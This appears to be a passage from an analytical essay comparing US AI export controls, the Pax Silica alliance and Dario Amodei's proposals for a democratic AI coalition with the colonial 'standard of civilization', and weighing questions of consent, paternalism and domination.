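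The June directive was worse in this respect. Customers in Paris or Tokyo lost a product overnight because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. RUSI found that European leaders who met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive at a summit that month were at best trying to join a conversation between the two, and did not discuss the directive. RUSI asks who sets such tiers, on what published criteria, and what people given less access can do about it. Nineteenth-century powers had to write their terms into a treaty. Chicago Policy Review notes that whoever hosts a model can weaken or withdraw it after a customer has come to depend on it, and expects Washington eventually to give allies different versions of the same model.

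Countries had to do much more to meet the standard of civilization than to get more chips under the Diffusion Rule. Japan rewrote its civil law and its constitution over four decades, whereas a middle-tier government could have doubled its quota with one agreement. Before the rule, the Emirati company G42 obtained American chips after months of negotiation by selling its stakes in Chinese firms, removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and taking Microsoft as a partner. G42 had to choose a side, which is much less intrusive than having to adopt another country's legal system. But doubling its quota would not have lifted a country into the top tier. Even companies with special approval would have received clusters of chips about a year behind what the department thought the most advanced models would need.

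The June directive resembles Tzouvala's "logic of biology" in one respect, since no foreigner could gain access to the models through good conduct. But a nationality rule is cruder, because it separated Americans from everyone else without ranking the foreigners. It treated a British engineer at Anthropic the same as a Chinese general.

The demand to conform is most visible in rules that reach into domestic law. The Pax Silica statement on AI comes close to this, since its signatories make commitments about how they will regulate AI at home. But the European Union joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while keeping the strictest general AI law in any large market, so members can evidently disagree about regulation. Europe's own rules draw the same complaint. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that foreign firms adopt European standards because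 they fear fines and exclusion, and that scholars then mistake this compliance for moral agreement. They call this "a familiar civilizational script". They are right about compliance, but that shows only that European rules spread without consent, not that Europeans consider everyone else uncivilized.

### The case against the likeness

Defenders of the controls can argue that the tiers follow security, not culture, and the membership lists support them. The Diffusion Rule put Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the top tier, and more than half of NATO's members, including Poland and Greece, in the middle one with Switzerland, Israel and India. This order does not match Lorimer's ranking of peoples. The Tech Capital reports that Helberg calls Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", and its members do seem to have been chosen partly for what they supply, such as Australia for its minerals and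 Japan for its manufacturing.

The distinction is real but less sharp than it sounds, because alliances also affected how the old standard was applied. Britain gave up its courts in Japan while it was worried about Russia in East Asia. Britain and the United States gave up their courts in China in 1943, when China was their ally against Japan and its courts were in no better order than before. Civilization was the official test, but a state's usefulness often decided when it passed. Washington now judges states by their usefulness without the official test, which is at least more honest. It also avoids the insult, since telling Poland that its export controls are loose does not imply that Poles are backward.

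The favoured group also includes autocracies that a test of good government would have excluded. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and Kazakhstan, which joined in June, do not choose their governments in competitive elections. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) describes the group as part of a strategy to push allies to stop working with rivals such as China. Saudi Arabia, which would also fail a test of good government, is not a member but has a large AI deal of its own with the United States, according to Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*.

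This is strong evidence that Pax Silica does not reward liberal institutions, but weaker evidence of a break with the past. European lawyers always counted Tsarist Russia as civilized, though it had serfs until 1861 and no parliament until 1906. The old standard was stricter for outsiders than for members, and a modern ranking could be unfair in the same way without mentioning culture.

The best argument against the likeness is that a country that failed the standard of civilization lost some of its power to govern itself. Foreign judges tried cases on Chinese soil and foreign governments fixed Japan's tariffs, while peoples whom Lorimer called savage often lost their independence. A country in the middle tier of the Diffusion Rule would have had fewer chips, but it would have kept its courts, taxes and laws. States have a recognized right to decide what leaves their territory, and nobody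 is entitled to buy another country's most advanced technology just because it is useful. Refusing to sell people something does not amount to ruling them without their consent, which is what the paternalist argument for empire tries to justify.

American controls go beyond American goods. They also stop a Taiwanese factory from selling to an Indian buyer, so Washington decides what two other countries may trade with each other. And if AI becomes as necessary to an economy as electricity, the power to withhold it would give a supplier a good deal of control over its customers' policies. Nkrumah described foreign lenders as having this kind of control. This is a reason for allies, as much as anyone, to worry about domination, but it is a different complaint from the one Japan had in 1886.

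How much control tiered access gives depends on whether customers have alternatives. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of downloadable Chinese models, and that Huawei markets another Chinese model in Africa and Latin America. The best downloadable models trail the best American ones by months. Singapore belongs to both Pax Silica and the international AI organization that China promotes. Meiji Japan had less choice, because although it could play European powers off against one another over the timing of a treaty, they all had the same kind of courts in its ports.

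Wertheim (2026) writes in *Who says ‘we’ white man?* that Pax Silica is "reinventing colonialism for the digital age". The Philippine hub is the best test of this claim because it is the only case in which the United States reportedly asked for legal powers on another country's soil. Bingcang refused, and the project went on, whereas Japanese officials in 1858, who had seen American warships in Edo Bay, did not think they could refuse. The hub could still turn out badly for Filipinos. Munoz warns that assembly work brings many jobs but little of the profit, and the Aeta and the farmers around the site may have as little say as their government allows them. How the hub turns out depends mostly on what Manila signs. Philippine presidents serve a single six-year term, so Filipinos cannot vote Marcos out over the deal, but they will choose his successor. The Next Web notes that investment agreements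 made under one president have been vulnerable to reversal under the next.

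## Do proposals for a democratic AI coalition repeat the civilizing argument?

Pax Silica admits autocracies that have useful industries. Some people who work on AI would prefer an alliance with a political condition for entry. Democracies would lead in advanced AI, share it among members and deny its key inputs to adversaries. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for such a coalition in three essays, changing its terms over the course of them.

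### The proposals

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that "powerful AI" could do. He means systems that outperform Nobel laureates in most fields and can run as millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected such AI to defeat most diseases and speed up growth in poor countries. But he saw no reason to think it would favour democracy, because it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted democracies to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", to stop autocracies from overpowering them or using AI to abuse their own citizens.

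Amodei called the plan an "entente strategy" and credited it to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute. The democracies would secure the supply of chips, expand quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. Their lead would give them military superiority, which he called "the stick". "The carrot" would be a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, he expected the remaining adversaries to be better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger enemy alone. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up.

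Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), based his argument mainly on the dangers of AI. He feared that a government that controlled powerful AI could outsmart every other country's army and set up a "global totalitarian dictatorship". He considered the Chinese Communist Party the greatest risk, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. He listed democracies that lead in AI next, followed by autocracies with large data centres and then AI companies. He wanted democracies to stop selling chips to China and to supply AI to their own armed forces and intelligence services, but never to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

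The most detailed version is in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Members would share chips and the machines that make them, test dangerous models to compatible standards, defend one another and speed up the approval of new medicines. Each would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for its own citizens. Democracies would join first, and other countries could follow once they were prepared to meet the standards, which Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually do. He also promised that each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which must mean that a country chooses to accept limits on its domestic policy when it joins, as it does under many treaties. In 2024 Amodei had asked countries to support a strategy to promote democracy, but by 2026 he was asking them mainly to follow rules about AI.

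In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States and its allies should first make sure of winning the AI race. They could then offer China and other adversaries a share of the benefits and "noninterference in their affairs" in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). His plan is coercive, since he expected China to accept for lack of any other option. But it has almost nothing in common with the civilizing mission, because he didn't ask any country to become a democracy.

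Amodei has much to gain if governments follow his advice. Denying chips to China holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a government that arms itself with AI has to buy it from companies like his. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, which Wertheim calls "sky-high". But Amodei also wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's own. His financial interest is a good reason to check his claims about danger with people who don't share that interest, but it does not refute those claims.

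### The six premises

Amodei asserts the gap premise in two forms. He thinks a nation three years behind in AI might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and he thinks democracies have better institutions than autocracies. At the end of his 2024 essay, he argues that ordinary intuitions about fairness and autonomy lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values if people follow them through. He writes that humanity was already heading there and that AI is a chance "to get us there more quickly". Condorcet and Mill also believed that history had a direction and that advanced nations could speed it up. But Amodei derives the direction from intuitions he attributes to everyone, not from a ranking of peoples, and he says the triumph of liberal democracy may not be likely.

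Amodei mostly rejects the premise that some peoples are incapable of self-government. Mill thought some peoples needed a despot until they matured, whereas Amodei thinks despots stop people from governing themselves. He describes the Chinese people as the most likely victims of their government's AI, with no say in what their government does. The adolescence in the title of his second essay is that of humanity as a whole, including democracies.

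Amodei comes closer to the premise when he writes about poor countries and people who refuse new technology. He suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could help poor countries grow, and he worries that "the people who are least able to make good decisions" will refuse the tools that would improve their decisions. These passages assume that some people would do better with guidance. But he expects such refusals in rich countries too, and his evidence that good economic planning works comes from East Asian governments that planned their own economies.

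The benefit premise is the one Amodei asserts most strongly. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20 per cent a year, half from AI-assisted economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. At that rate, if the population did not grow, sub-Saharan Africa's income of about $2,000 a head would pass $12,000 in ten years, which is close to China's level when he wrote. Amodei stresses that this will not happen by default. Nobody can yet measure these gains, whereas economists could measure what Indian railways did to farm incomes. Because the gains would come through trade and aid, they give no reason for foreigners to govern anyone.

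Amodei's argument depends on the trust premise, because outsiders could not remove a coalition with overwhelming military power. He doubts the premise more than most imperialists did, since he ranks democracies second among the dangers. But the safeguards he describes in detail protect people inside the democracies. He would forbid the American government to use fully autonomous weapons against Americans, but accepts there is a case for using them against foreign adversaries. People in countries outside the coalition would have to rely on its good conduct, much as people in Bengal had to rely on Parliament.

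Amodei himself cites the East India Company and the American monopolies of the Gilded Age as companies that captured the state or took on its powers. He concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each must have checks on its power. The comparison is apt, but he applies it only to what such a company does to its own country, which also worried Burke. Burke's larger complaint was on behalf of the Indians the Company governed, who could not hold it to account.

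Amodei offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as an example of a check. The idea resembles Mill's hope that specialists with no stake in the profits would govern well. The trust has the same weakness, because the public it is supposed to serve does not choose its members.

No foreign rule would begin under these proposals, so the exit premise does not apply in its original form, but the coalition would still have special advantages that might not end. In 2024 Amodei hoped that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", which is the opposite of promising to give it up. In 2026 he hoped that everyone would join, which would end the advantage because there would be no outsiders. He gave no date and did not say who would judge whether a country had met the standards, whereas the League of Nations had a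 commission to consider that question for Iraq.

Amodei rejects the permission premise more clearly than the others. He writes of people who refuse beneficial technology, "I don't think it is ethically okay to coerce people". He also asks how poor countries' governments might come to adopt AI advisers in a way that respects self-determination. He does favour coercing hostile governments, but to protect others, not for those governments' own good.

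### Likeness and difference

The proposals resemble the civilizing argument more in their structure than in their premises. The founders would write the standards and later members would meet them, as Japan met a standard that Europeans had written. Poor countries appear mainly as recipients. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026), a former United Nations official, points out that the June essay mentions the developing world once, as "a recipient of benefits" that the coalition might hand out. In the outcome the proposals hope for, every country has joined, which means that every country has accepted the founders' values on AI. Wertheim's question about the AI industry, who exactly "we" are, also applies to the coalition.

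The differences are larger than the similarities. Coalition members would not appoint governors, collect taxes or run courts in other countries. A country could also decline to join, which makes the coalition different from a conquest even if its existing members wrote the rules. Amodei's case against selling chips to China would still hold if the Chinese government ruled its people well, as long as it threatened other countries.

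The distinction between paternalism and preventing harm to others is useful here, because Amodei combines three aims:

- He wants to stop autocracies from attacking or dominating other countries. This is self-defence, and it needs no claim about anyone's maturity.
- He wants to stop autocracies from using AI to crush their own citizens. This protects people from their rulers, so it is not paternalistic either, any more than stopping a massacre is.
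- He wants the world to become democratic. This is paternalistic if outsiders impose it on a people for its own good, without knowing whether that people wants it.

He could give up the last aim and keep most of his policies. In the January essay he mentions a possible stronger position, that autocracy may simply be unacceptable once powerful AI exists, as feudalism became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who held that view would want to change even governments that threatened nobody abroad, and would then need some version of the argument for liberal empire.

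### The critics

Ryan's objection is mostly practical. A biological weapon designed with AI would kill people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition, so the rules have to apply wherever the danger is. That requires inspection, and countries are unlikely to accept inspection under rules they had no part in writing. Ryan thinks this exclusion hurts democracies more than it would hurt other states, because democracies base their claim to lead on democratic legitimacy. He prefers the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He admits that inspection is hard to agree on, since in 2001 the United States abandoned a decade of work on verifying the ban on biological weapons.

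The nuclear example supports Ryan less clearly than he suggests. The treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and asked everyone else to renounce them, and India refused to sign because it considered this discriminatory. But the parties meet every five years to review the treaty, and in 1995 they decided together to extend it indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons have fewer rights under the treaty but an equal say in its rules, and Amodei has not offered outsiders that much.

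*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs as a reply to Amodei's January essay, attacks the argument from self-defence. The magazine argues that autocracy concerns how a country treats its own people, and that the relevant question is whether the country is aggressive. By that measure it considers the United States much more dangerous than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after 2001 and the seizure of Venezuela's president. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like preparations for attack and provoke the other to arm. It considers the word "entente" ominous because one of the alliances that went to war in 1914 had that name.

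Not every autocratic government is aggressive, which undermines any proposal that treats every autocracy as a threat. But a state's behavior while others could resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave with an overwhelming lead in AI. This is a reason to fear a Chinese lead, even if China's government has been restrained so far, and equally a reason to fear an American lead. Amodei accepts part of this when he warns that democracies may abuse AI, but he wants them to win first and restrain themselves afterwards.

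Amodei has a better reply on self-determination. A government that could read every conversation and pick out dissenters before they met would be almost impossible to overthrow, and its people would permanently lose control of their political future. If it then dominated its neighbours, they would lose control of their future too. People who care about self-determination therefore cannot treat an autocratic lead in AI as the neutral option. This reply justifies preventing an autocratic lead, but a balance of power might do that without a democratic lead. Amodei answers that a balance could still divide the world into spheres in which each autocracy represses its own people. That argument no longer relies on self-defence, and his opponents can fairly ask what those people want and whether anyone has asked them.

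The physicist Max Tegmark objects that the entente strategy would fail even on its own terms. He calls it "fundamentally flawed", whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and reports that some supporters privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". In the version of his essay on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2024), he describes the resulting competition as a "suicide race" that only machines will win, and recommends building AI as a tool instead. If he is right that nobody could control the most powerful systems, the coalition cannot deliver the benefits it promises or be trusted with those systems. Amodei agrees that the risk is real, but argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. That depends on democracies using the time to take more care, and the 2024 plan also called for "scaling quickly".

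Another group of critics calls the AI industry itself colonial. Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, define colonialism as a drive to seize assets across the world for the benefit of elites, combined with a mindset that justifies the seizure. Their examples are the use of writers' and artists' work to train models and the land and resources that data centres consume. They note that Pope Leo XIV used the word "colonialism" for the industry's power in an encyclical. The historian Quinn Slobodian had already criticized their earlier books in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. He argued that an empire is a state that rules diverse peoples through hierarchy, and that calling powerful companies empires expresses shock without adding much to the analysis. He also pointed out that more than half of Americans own shares in these companies, directly or through pensions and funds,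 which has few parallels among colonized peoples. Couldry and Mejias answer that although capitalism still orders the world, colonialism helped bring it to its present stage.

Slobodian is right about the word, since training a model on a novel without permission may be theft but doesn't involve governing anyone. But Couldry and Mejias identify a problem that a comparison of governments can miss. A coalition could respect every country's independence and still leave the chips, models and profits with its founders, while describing what it passed on as generosity. Naoroji made a similar complaint when he acknowledged the benefits of British rule and then counted what had left India. Slobodian suggests a digital non-aligned movement, named after the Asian and African states that met at Bandung in 1955, whose governments would build enough capacity of their own to bargain. He gives Brazil's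 push to store data and build data centres at home as an example.

### When refusal means little

Even if the coalition keeps every promise in the June essay and forces nobody to join, outsiders would face armies they cannot resist, and only members would get the best medicines and fastest growth. Amodei wrote in January that a contest between one country with powerful AI and others without it would be like "a war between humans and mice". The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors among the Aztecs. A government in the Aztecs' position might sign an agreement it did not want, so its signature would be weak evidence that it joined willingly.

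The American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by asking whether a proposal leaves people better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. A coalition that shares a new malaria vaccine in return for a promise not to spy on citizens is making an offer, because a country that declines loses nothing it had. If the coalition also stops a Taiwanese factory from selling chips to that country, it leaves the country worse off and moves towards a threat. Amodei proposes both, since he wants it to become "less and less attractive" to stay outside. His reason for denying chips to a government preparing for war does not apply to a country like Malawi if it merely declines to sign. A coalition that penalized peaceful refusal would be using a kind of force to obtain consent, and could not cite that consent as its justification.

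Even a scrupulous coalition would dominate outsiders in the republican sense, because they would depend on it to remain scrupulous. Amodei's best answer is that membership is open, but this would be a much better answer if countries could also safely refuse to join.

### Weakening autocracies from inside

Amodei wants democracies to provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines every dissident with an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Serbia's ruler Slobodan Milošević. In January 2026 he added that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomes the strategy as a peaceful route to democracy in China. He expects unblocked information to help Chinese citizens build a movement for reform, and adds that the democracies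 could probably "buy democratic reforms" even sooner by offering the benefits of AI.

Giving people uncensored information leaves the decision with them, since they can ignore it, and it fits Mill's argument that a people must win its own freedom. It may even be the best way to find out what they want, because opinion polls are unreliable in a country that punishes people for their opinions. Secret sabotage gives them no choice, and if a power station fails, they suffer before their rulers do. If a coalition offers medicine in exchange for reforms and the ruler refuses, patients go without it, although the coalition could avoid this by attaching conditions to chips and never to vaccines.

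But a very persuasive AI could do much more than inform. Amodei himself warns that personal AI agents could in effect brainwash people into any ideology. In 2024 he wrote that the coalition "probably" would not need to deliver propaganda, which is a weak assurance. Rawls's example of a process that could convert anyone to either of two faiths applies closely. If an AI could talk a Chinese student into or out of liberalism with equal ease, her conversion would not show that she had chosen to be free. Giving her information that she can check against other sources and argue with does not raise the same problem.

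Democracies could also ask whether they would accept the same treatment. Amodei worries about TikTok as a channel for Chinese propaganda, so he presumably would not accept a Chinese AI adviser built to help Americans overthrow their government. He could reply that Americans, unlike people in autocracies, can already vote their rulers out. That is a good reason to help people who cannot, but it does not justify deceiving them.

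### Stopping other countries' AI projects

Amadori and colleagues describe a belief that the first country to build superintelligence could use its lead to stop every other AI programme, by threats or by attack. Amodei proposes denying rivals the materials they need, not bombing their data centres. Still, someone who believes a badly controlled AI could kill everyone will eventually have to consider whether force would be justified.

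The justification for such an attack would be preventing harm to others, which does not depend on the civilizing argument. Self-determination gives a people the right to choose its own government and make its own mistakes, but not to risk everyone else's lives. If the danger were certain and imminent, it would not matter whether the target was immature or badly governed, and the case for attacking a democracy would be as strong as the case for attacking a dictatorship.

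If the danger comes from building superintelligence before anyone can control it, the coalition's own projects are dangerous too, and the argument supports a limit on everyone. A coalition that stopped other programmes and continued its own would also have to claim that only its members could build such systems safely. That claim assumes a gap in engineering competence, and the coalition would be judging its own competence. The United States and Britain misjudged even another country's programme in 2003, when they invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected rivals to sabotage any state that came close to a monopoly, so an attempt to gain one could start the war it was meant to prevent.

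An attack on a data centre would also give the attackers no right to stay and govern. Its purpose would be complete once the danger had passed, but someone would have to inspect the site to confirm that. In Iraq, the search for weapons soon stopped being a reason for the occupiers to be there, and they stayed to rebuild the state.

### What would keep a coalition from becoming a civilizing mission

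Colonial history suggests four conditions. The June 2026 proposal goes some way towards the first.

| Condition | What it would require | Imperial failure it addresses | Amodei's June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A peaceful country can refuse without losing what it already had | Otis refused the Filipinos a truce in which to decide about peace | States join voluntarily, but staying outside becomes costlier |
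| Voice | New members can vote to change the standards | Japan rewrote its laws to a European test | Not mentioned |
| Outside review | People whom the coalition did not appoint judge admissions and claims of danger | Britain's opinion carried most weight on whether Iraq was ready | Independent tests for AI models, but none for the coalition |
| Binding end | Special powers lapse on a date unless outsiders agree to renew them | Congress promised independence once there was "a stable government" | No date |

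Requiring new members to meet standards that others wrote does not by itself repeat the civilizing argument. Before it joined the European Union in 2004, Poland had to adopt a large body of law that it had played no part in writing. It then gained votes, a judge on the Union's court and the right to leave. If Poles had been permanently subject to the rules without a vote, critics could fairly have called the arrangement a standard of civilization.

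Having a say matters to existing allies as well as to new members. The June 2026 directive cut off people in allied countries from two American models, and those countries' governments had no vote on it. Under Amodei's proposal, members would share chips freely, but he does not say what a member could do if Washington stopped sharing.

The conditions have drawbacks. If every country had a say, governments that spy on their citizens would help write the rules against spying. A review body at the United Nations might give China and Russia a veto over measures aimed at them. Amodei expects the critical period for building powerful AI to come within the next several years, which is less time than the mandates commission took to approve a single country's independence. He could reasonably refuse to delay the defence of democracies until a new institution is created.

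Not every part of the plan needs to meet all four conditions. Democracies can defend themselves, and keep their own chips from a government that threatens them, without anyone's permission. They need permission to set terms for everyone or to penalize countries that threaten no one. A coalition that could not wait for outside review could limit itself to defence in the meantime and put an expiry date on its export controls.
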